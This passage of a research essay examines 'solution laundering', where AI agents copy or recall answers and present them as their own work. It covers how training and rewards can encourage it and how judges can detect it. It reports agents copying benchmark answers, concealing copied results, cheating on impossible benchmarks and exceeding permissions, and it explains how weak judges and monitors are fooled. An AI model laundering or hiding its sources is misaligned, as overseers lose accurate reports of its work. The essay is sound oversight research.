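One question asks where you put your grapes before checking out. Given the hint "grocery cart", the model can write that the answer should be a place for groceries and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. This rationale then enters the training data, in the researchers' words, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

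Rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on a set of common-sense questions, but only from 10.1% to 10.7% on school mathematics. On two-digit addition, a single round raised the model's accuracy from under 1% to 32%.

These training examples resemble a laundered solution because the answer came first and nothing in the text reveals that. But Zelikman and colleagues misled nobody, and they had removed the answer from the prompt, so the model learned to write that kind of reasoning when it had only the question, not to hide an answer it could see.

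*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training that comes closer to teaching laundering directly. To create a model with a known fault to study, the researchers left the correct answer in the prompt and asked for "plausible reasoning" that led to it. A model trained this way practises writing a derivation for an answer it already has, as a laundering agent does after looking one up.

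#### Telling the model to hide the answer

A developer who uses supplied answers might try to make the reasoning more natural by telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that this makes the reasoning depend on the answer more. They measured how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word:

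dependence = average of (uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with the answer)

On Peng and colleagues' rescaled measure, the instruction raised dependence on the answer from 47.5 to 52.5, while the overlap in wording between the reasoning and the answer fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2. They compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then can't stop. The model may have to keep track of the answer to avoid giving it away. They didn't test that explanation directly, but their measurements show that text can look less influenced by an answer while depending on it more.

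Training on such reasoning can also make a model worse at problems whose answers it doesn't have. An 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on reasoning written with the answers visible. Telling the writer to hide the answers raised the score only to 35.0%. The score reached 44.2% when the writer was a specially trained model that first planned the abstract structure of the reasoning.

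The visible answers probably didn't cause the whole drop. Peng and colleagues note that their training questions contained no comparable mathematics, and the AIME results don't include a model trained on ordinary reasoning about the same questions. In a smaller comparison on general questions, ordinary reasoning beat the answer-visible kind by only about one point, 45.2 to 44.0.

#### Teachers that see the solution

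Newer methods use the answer in a less obvious way. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review a technique called on-policy self-distillation, which has already produced more than two hundred works. A model, the "student", attempts a problem. A second copy, the "teacher", gets the same problem plus the reference solution and doesn't write an attempt of its own. At each word of the student's attempt, it gives the probabilities it would have assigned to every possible next word. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the gap

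D = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student),

where the sum covers all the possible next words.

The student never sees the solution, but training rewards it for writing as if it had. When factoring 8051, a teacher that knows the factors would favor going straight to 90² − 7² over trying to divide by 3. Robert and Qader describe several studies in which this kind of training suppressed words such as "wait" and "maybe", which a model uses while it explores alternatives. In one study, the accuracy of models trained to reason at length fell by up to 17% in relative terms. Macar and colleagues found that "Wait" became rarer when a hint was present, and this kind of training can make that style permanent. Laundering would then be harder to spot, because solutions the model did derive itself would also lack the hesitation and false starts that a judge might look for.

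Yang and colleagues found a stranger effect. Their student began to mention a "reference solution" that it had never seen. In one answer, it worked out a result, claimed that the reference solution disagreed, and went back to check its calculation. Such mentions became more common throughout 100 steps of training, while accuracy peaked in the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The researchers explain this by splitting what training tries to minimise into two parts:

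total gap = gap the student can close + information only the teacher has

The student can't remove the second part because it doesn't have the solution. Once it has learned most of what it can, training increasingly pushes it to use the look of the question to guess what the solution would contain.

This is almost the reverse of laundering, since the student claims a source it doesn't have. But an honest attempt can also turn into a laundered one when a model changes its working because an authority disagrees. A developer might filter out phrases like "the reference solution says" without removing the habit that produces them.

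Leakage isn't inevitable. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) used related methods on an agent benchmark and found that the share of runs with leaked information didn't increase over training. Developers also have a practical reason to keep final answers from the teacher, since showing them can make the student perform worse. *CEPO* (2026) reports that two forms of self-distillation left models worse than before training on four of five benchmarks. Robert and Qader describe a comparison in which the student scored 59.5 when the teacher knew the final answer, 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, and 71.3 when it had hints about the steps. Even so, the method is spreading, and *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) lists agent tasks among the method's extensions.

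These studies measured accuracy and the influence of supplied answers. They didn't give the trained models a search tool and check whether the models hid what they found, so the link from this training to laundering is still a plausible guess.

### Rewards for understanding

A developer who worries about copied answers might reward the agent only if it also passes a comprehension test. Such a test can't show who found the solution, but it does change which kind of laundering pays. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that honest solvers pass 95% of the time, launderers who barely read the solution pass 50% of the time, and those who study it pass 97% of the time. An agent that fails gets no points. With the other numbers unchanged, the average rewards are:

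- honest work: 0.3 × 0.95 ≈ 0.29
- laundering without studying: 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.50 − 0.05 ≈ 0.38
- laundering after studying: 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.97 − 0.05 ≈ 0.78

The test greatly reduces the reward for careless laundering but hardly affects the reward for careful laundering. An agent that already launders can double its reward by studying the answer it copied, so training would push it to do that long before pushing it to solve problems by itself.

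For some purposes this is an improvement. An agent that understands the solutions it finds can explain them to users and is more likely to notice mistakes in them. But treating the reward as protection against laundering is harmful, because the agents that remain after training would be the ones the test can't catch. The weak grader in the word-count experiment stopped being useful in a similar way, except that the model there learned to fool its grader, while a studious launderer would actually understand the solution.

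Testing the agent on new problems it can't look up changes the payoff. Such a test rewards the ability to solve problems, so the agent has an incentive to improve p.

### Rewards for disclosure

The most direct remedy is to give partial credit for a lookup that the agent admits to. Giving 0.5 points reduces the detection rate needed to deter laundering to 21%. However, an agent that can solve 30% of problems would then score higher by looking up every answer and admitting it than by trying to solve the problems itself, so it would stop practising.

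OpenAI's "confessions", introduced in late 2025, avoid this by rewarding honesty separately from the answer. After the model answers, it writes a report that lists the requirements for a good answer and whether its own answer met them. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting to a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

The argument for training models to confess also compares expected rewards. If an honest program has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance, training favours the hack. The judge that scores the model's confession may be just as easy to fool, so a false report might also succeed 50% of the time. But a model that cheated can usually prove it by pointing to what it did, and if the judge accepts such proof more than half the time, an honest report gets more reward on average.

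In the laundering model, suppose the judge accepts a true admission 95% of the time and accepts a false denial unless it detects the laundering, which happens with probability d. Admitting then earns more expected reward than denying once d is above 5%, whereas deterring the laundering itself requires a d of 32%. A check far too weak to stop an agent from laundering might therefore still be enough to get the agent to admit it.

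The results so far are encouraging. In the word-count experiment, the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100% during training, even though the same weak model judged them. In a later training run, Barak and colleagues tested the model on several kinds of bad behaviour it hadn't been trained to confess. When it misbehaved, it became more likely to state that this had made it fail an objective. Results on one test of deliberate underperformance seemed to get worse, but mostly because the model admitted to giving wrong answers without fully explaining why.

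Confessions have limits that matter for laundering:

- They don't make laundering less profitable, because an honest solver can earn the same reward for its report as a launderer who confesses. Barak and colleagues say that the method reports misbehaviour and doesn't prevent it.
- The model is more likely to miss a failure that came from confusion than one it intended. An agent that recalled a solution without realising it, or lost track of a source in a summary, would have nothing to confess as far as it could tell.
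- The model may answer the questions it gets honestly but leave out things nobody asked about, so the report would have to ask about sources.
- In many of the tests that measured the influence of hints and biases, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought. Those tests are closer to laundering than the word-count task is.

After seeing Mythos Preview misbehave in early internal use, Anthropic added training tasks that penalise actions such as exceeding permissions. In some of these, the transcript begins after the model has misbehaved, and training teaches it to admit what went wrong and avoid making things worse. Completing the original task earns no reward, so hiding the problem doesn't protect the model's score. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups in the final version, but it hasn't isolated how much these tasks contributed. The tasks also concerned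 permissions and destructive actions, so any effect on solution laundering would have to carry over from those.

Both approaches work best when the judge can check what the agent reports. If an agent confesses that a sentence has the wrong number of words, the judge can count them. If it admits that it found 83 × 97 on a web page, the judge can open the page. But if the agent says it factored 8051 by itself and the judge has only the derivation, d is zero. The false denial then earns at least as much as the truth and takes no more effort to write.

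## What evidence does show where a solution came from

A judge who sees only a derivation of the factors of 8051 can't check whether the agent found them itself. The evidence has to come from records made while the agent worked, or from conditions the judge set before it started.

### The informed oversight problem

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a general form of this difficulty, the "informed oversight" problem. An overseer rewards an agent for its actions, but the agent may know things about those actions that the overseer doesn't. One of Christiano's examples is an agent that is supposed to produce original work but may plagiarise instead. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders gives a version in which the agent uses a library to write a critical analysis, and the overseer can look at only a small fraction of the books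 while grading. The agent knows which book it copied and the overseer doesn't, so a copied analysis can receive as much reward as an original one.

A more intelligent overseer doesn't necessarily solve this. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent that solves a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions and submits only some of the digits. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will probably reach a different solution, so it can't tell whether the agent's digits belong to a valid one. To reward the agent correctly, the overseer needs to know what the agent knew when it chose those digits.

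In the Sudoku case, the agent can show its full solution and has every reason to. A comment on the Arbital article points out that in other cases there is no short proof that an action is good, only a proof that it is bad, and the same is true of originality. If an agent opened a web page containing "83 × 97", that is strong evidence that it copied, but no single document proves that an agent copied nothing. An honest agent therefore can't clear itself by explaining more, and an agent that copied its answer won't volunteer the page it used.

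Saunders's proposal is to make a small chance of detection enough by raising the penalty to match. Suppose the library has a million books and the overseer checks 1,000 at random, so the chance of finding the copied one is 0.001. If an accepted analysis earns 1 point and a detected copy loses 1,000, copying earns on average

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.001 points.

The proposal assumes that at least one of the overseer's possible checks would expose the copying, and that the agent can correctly predict how the rule affects its reward. One side effect, Saunders notes, is that an agent trying not to repeat some book by accident might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, even if readers would value the Shakespeare essay more. Also, with a penalty this large, a single false alarm per 1,000 honest analyses would lower the average reward for honest writing to −0.001 points.

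In the discussion that followed, Saunders suggested that a sufficiently intelligent overseer could improve its chances of detection by monitoring which books the agent opened or by reading parts of its memory. A commenter replied that this made the proposal mostly the same as Christiano's original one, with the same doubt about whether the overseer could understand how the agent works. Relying on that understanding comes close to assuming the problem is solved, though the commenter granted that a 1-in-1,000 chance of detection is somewhat easier to get than a 90% chance.

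The commenter also objected that a reinforcement learning agent learns only from rewards it receives, so the huge penalties have to occur during training. To estimate an action's average reward to within ε, an agent needs roughly Var(R)/ε² attempts, where Var(R) is the reward's variance. In the library example the variance is about 1,000, so estimating the average reward for copying to within 0.1 points would take about 100,000 attempts.

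Another reader asked Christiano why it mattered whether an AI could make original art. Christiano answered with a higher-stakes case, in which someone rewards an AI whenever it looks as if nobody has attacked their computers, and the AI learns to disable whatever would have revealed an attack. Originality was only an illustration of that wider problem. In solution laundering, originality matters in itself when somebody wants to measure an agent's ability, get an independent check or give credit. For these narrower aims, the judge only has to find out whether a source supplied the solution, not everything the agent knows.

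Christiano also noted that an overseer can check which artworks an agent looked at if it keeps them in an external memory, but would need new techniques if the agent's weights had memorised them. The same division limits most of the available evidence:

| Evidence | Web search | Files and tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed environment | Rules it out | Rules it out if nobody left the answer inside | Doesn't help |
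| New problem | Rules out a finished solution | Rules out a finished solution if the judge keeps it elsewhere | Rules out a finished solution |
| Access record | Shows what the agent opened | Shows what the agent opened | Doesn't help |
| Dated intermediate work | Rules out sources opened later | Rules out sources opened later | Doesn't help |
| Seeded error | Exposes some copying | Exposes some copying | Helps only if the error was in the training data |
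| Matched runs | Measure average dependence | Measure average dependence | Need two models that learned different things |

### Closed environments

Wang and colleagues recommend testing research agents in isolated sandboxes so that the agents can't look up answers online. But the sandbox itself may contain the answer. Hamin and Edelman mention agents on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, that found information about later versions of the code in the project's git history, the record of changes to the code.

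*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested a hacking agent with web access on old competition challenges. For one challenge, the agent installed a Python package that other researchers had published for the benchmark and read the answer from it. Blocking search engines would not have prevented this if the agent could still install packages.

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that a test environment has to be harder to break than the task is to solve. They suggest telling an agent to break the environment on a fixed budget, such as $10,000 of computation. If the agent fails, the environment is probably safe for tasks that cost less than that to solve honestly, though they accept that this isn't guaranteed.

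Isolation also removes legitimate help. Lee and colleagues point out that human contestants normally start a hacking challenge by searching for similar weaknesses and techniques. An agent without internet access may therefore score lower than it would in ordinary use, and that score will mislead anyone who plans to give the agent a search engine.

### New problems

If nobody has published a solution, an agent can't copy a finished one from the web or remember it from training. For factoring, new problems cost almost nothing. The judge picks two secret 20-digit primes and multiplies them, and there are far too many such products for any table to list. (8051 itself would be a poor choice, since it is small enough for old factor tables.)

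Tests in research mathematics take much more expert work. Abouzaid and colleagues, who run First Proof, estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year. For the second round, they needed 30 expert referees to grade ten problems. They had also dropped two candidate problems before the test, one because an AI system immediately reduced it to a published result, and the other because an AI search found a reference from which it followed quickly.

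Even this screening can leak a problem. In the first round, the organisers tried their questions on commercial models with data sharing for training turned off, but Google still kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. In the second round, they used only connections that kept no data. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available that way, so they couldn't screen the problems with it, although it was one of the four systems they later tested.

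The solution to a new problem may still rest on an old idea, as when three of those systems adapted Richard Schwartz's published proof. New problems may also be harder or easier than old ones. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live hacking contests with newly written challenges. The agents, which ran on older models such as GPT-4.1, solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of the old ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the old challenges in training, but the live ones may simply have been harder, and the two percentages fit either explanation.

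### Access records and dated work

An access record shows what the agent searched for, opened and received. According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a full transcript contains the instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. The tool calls and outputs are better evidence of where a solution came from than the agent's own commentary, because the program running the agent carries out the tool calls and can log each one whether or not the agent mentions it.

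Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend that this monitoring run outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't edit it. They also suggest labelling outside information and tracking the label as the agent processes it. The label might survive context compaction, so that a summary would include "factors: 83 and 97, from a web page" instead of just the factors.

When an agent is suspected of looking up an answer, its logs can show what it did. When Lee and colleagues gave their agent web search, its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 attempts to cheat in the logs. In 63, the agent copied the secret string directly from an outside source, and in the other 8 it used a published walkthrough.

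Hamin and Edelman say that reading all the logs by hand can take too long, that spot checks may miss rare cheating, and that AI tools can help. They found copied solutions in 0.3% of Cybench records. At that rate, a random sample of 100 records has only a 26% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require a sample of nearly 1,000.

A record can also make an honest agent look guilty if the agent opened a page only to check a finished result. Timestamped intermediate work helps in such cases. If the log shows the agent writing "8100 − 8051 = 49" at 10:02 and opening the page with the factors at 10:05, the page can't have supplied the idea.

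The timestamps must come from the program running the agent, since an agent can write any date in its notes. Someone also has to save the agent's working before compaction replaces it with a summary. First Proof required every system in its second round to log its input, output and reasoning text. Abouzaid and colleagues committed to publishing the logs so that outsiders can make this kind of comparison.

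Timestamps on an agent's work rule out only sources that the agent opened later. An agent that remembered 83 × 97 from the start could still write a convincing series of accurately timestamped drafts. Feng and colleagues found the same limit in Aletheia's logs.

### Seeded errors

A judge can also plant something in a source that an honest solver would have no reason to reproduce. Mapmakers have long done this with invented streets, which appear in a rival's map only if the rival copied. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend doing the same for agents by hiding random values, called canaries, in places the agent shouldn't reach. If an agent repeats a canary, it has accessed one of those places and its score can't be trusted.

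Suppose an agent must estimate a quantity without reading a certain file, and the judge puts a false value in that file, chosen at random from 1,000 plausible ones. An honest agent will hit that value by luck about once in 1,000 tries. If 20% of agents copy from the file and half of those repeat the value exactly, the chance that a matching agent copied is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 99.2%.

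No comprehension test could give a judge that much confidence. But an agent whose answer doesn't match still has an 11% chance of having copied, because half of the agents that copied changed the value or noticed that it was wrong. An agent that disguises perfect results, as Mythos Preview did, might well alter a copied number too.

The planted error has to be one that the agent won't easily catch. False factors of 8051 would fail because the agent can multiply them and find the mistake. When an answer is this easy to check, the judge can instead plant an arbitrary choice, such as an odd variable name. Schwartz's paper happened to contain such choices. Abouzaid and colleagues note that several of the AI solutions that adapted it kept even its labels B, T, D and H. The mathematics doesn't require those letters, so reusing them is much better evidence of copying than sharing the argument, which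 another solver might have found independently.

Hamin and Edelman describe a related experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

Unlike the other methods, seeding puts false information where other people may read it. This is acceptable in a sandbox, but a judge who planted false medical answers on the open web could harm people.

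### Matched runs

The judge can also run the same agent on comparable problems with and without access to sources. Suppose an agent solves 12 of 40 problems without access and 34 of 40 with it, and says that it derived all 34 solutions itself. The difference is

34 − 12 = 22,

so about 22 of the 34 solutions, or 65%, depended on access. With only 40 problems in each condition, chance could easily move that estimate, and anything from about 15 to 29 would be plausible.

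The comparison doesn't show which 22 solutions these were or how many answers the agent copied. The agent might have used the web only to look up definitions and standard theorems, and then derived all 34 solutions as it said. Or it might have copied all 34, including 12 it could have solved unaided. The result is a good reason to doubt the agent's claim, but the judge needs more evidence to reject it.

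The medical tests by Wang and colleagues show how much an access record adds. They ran Tongyi Deep Research with search off and on. On MedXpertQA, search raised its accuracy from 28.45% to 40.61%, or about 298 more right answers out of 2,450. Their detector found leaked answers to only 23 of those questions. Even if every leak produced a right answer, more than 90% of the gain came from something else, probably ordinary medical information.

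On MedMCQA, accuracy rose from 72.47% to 87.34%, or about 311 more right answers out of 2,089. The detector found 507 questions with leaked answers, which could explain the whole gain. But the agent would have got many of those questions right anyway, so leaks may explain much less of it. Search produced similar gains on the two benchmarks, and only the record shows that copying could account for one gain and not the other.

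A judge can narrow the comparison by blocking the suspected source and leaving the rest of the web open. Scale AI, which tests models, did this with Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. Hamin and Edelman report that performance fell by about 15%. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), the original study, gives that figure for the contaminated questions, so the effect on a whole benchmark would be much smaller.

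Matched runs at least double the cost of a test. Because they give averages, they are more useful to a developer deciding how far to trust an agent's scores than to a judge ruling on one submission.

### Why memory is the hardest route to exclude

A judge can disconnect an agent from the web, but not from its weights, which hold both the methods it needs and any solutions it has memorised. The forecasting experiment by Li and colleagues showed that telling a model to ignore what it remembers is unreliable. Lee and colleagues tried a similar instruction on the old hacking challenges, telling the agent to use no pre-trained knowledge about the assignment and rely on its own reasoning. Successes fell from 49 out of 360 to 35. They take this as a sign that part of the original score came from recalled solutions, but the drop is small enough to be chance, and the instruction may also have discouraged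 the agent from using legitimate knowledge.

A proper matched run would compare two models that differ only in whether they had learned the solution. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes approximating this with unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Researchers would remove a known result and the knowledge that directly supports it, then ask the model to derive the result from what is left. Success would be evidence that the model can come up with the result itself.

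It is hard to decide how much to remove. If researchers removed only the statement that 8051 = 83 × 97, the model might recover it from a remembered worked example. If they also removed Fermat's method, they would remove the ability the problem is meant to test, and a failure would be weak evidence about whether the original model had used recall. Incomplete unlearning can also leave traces of the answer. Even if the altered model solves the problem, the original model may have reached the answer in a different way.

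Developers can search their training data instead. If they find a page that contains the solution, this shows only that the model could have recalled it, though the page's date and wording may show whose work it was. If the submission also repeats an arbitrary feature of that page, such as Schwartz's labels, the model probably recalled the solution.

Failing to find a solution in the training data is also evidence, but only as strong as the search was thorough. A search for "8051 = 83 × 97" would miss a multiplication table with 83 down the side and 97 along the top. A proof may appear in another language or notation, or as a special case of a theorem stated without reference to the problem. The search also has to cover every stage of training, including text written by other models, since that text may contain solutions those models had learned. Outsiders usually can't search the data and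 have to rely on the developer. Probing the model's activations might add evidence, but few judges have the access this requires.

### Asking for sources instead

When nobody needs the agent's own work, a developer can ask the agent for its sources instead. The agent that looked up the factors of 8051 can then say so and link to the page. It doesn't need to invent a derivation, because the task no longer requires one, and a reward for disclosure no longer conflicts with a reward for solving the problem unaided.

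This is enough for most everyday requests, such as fixing a program or finding out whether somebody has already proved a theorem. It can also help with second opinions, since two agents that list the same page haven't checked each other. Readers can credit a source the agent names.

Someone still has to check an agent's list of sources. The academic systems in First Proof's second round tried to verify their citations, but Abouzaid and colleagues found many failures, including citations of papers that didn't contain the claimed results. A judge can catch that mistake by opening the cited paper, but needs a record of what the agent accessed to catch a missing source. A program could compare that record with the list and flag any page the agent opened that contains the answer but isn't listed.

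In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses Christiano's suggestion to reward an agent for both its action and an informative explanation of it. This can go wrong when a good explanation lowers the overseer's opinion of the action. If a grader marks an answer down on learning that it came from a forum, the agent still gains by leaving the forum out. The comment on the Arbital article warns that an agent may also choose actions because they give it more to explain. An agent that earned points for each source might open pages it didn't need. The reward should therefore depend on whether the list of sources is accurate and complete, regardless of how many sources it contains or how reputable they are.

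An agent's stated sources aren't enough to show what it can do on problems that nobody has solved, or whether it could carry out a dangerous task without help. Measuring those abilities still requires new problems. Stated sources also aren't enough to establish that a result is new, because an agent can truthfully report that it consulted nothing and still be repeating a proof it doesn't know it remembers. Somebody therefore has to search the literature before announcing a discovery.
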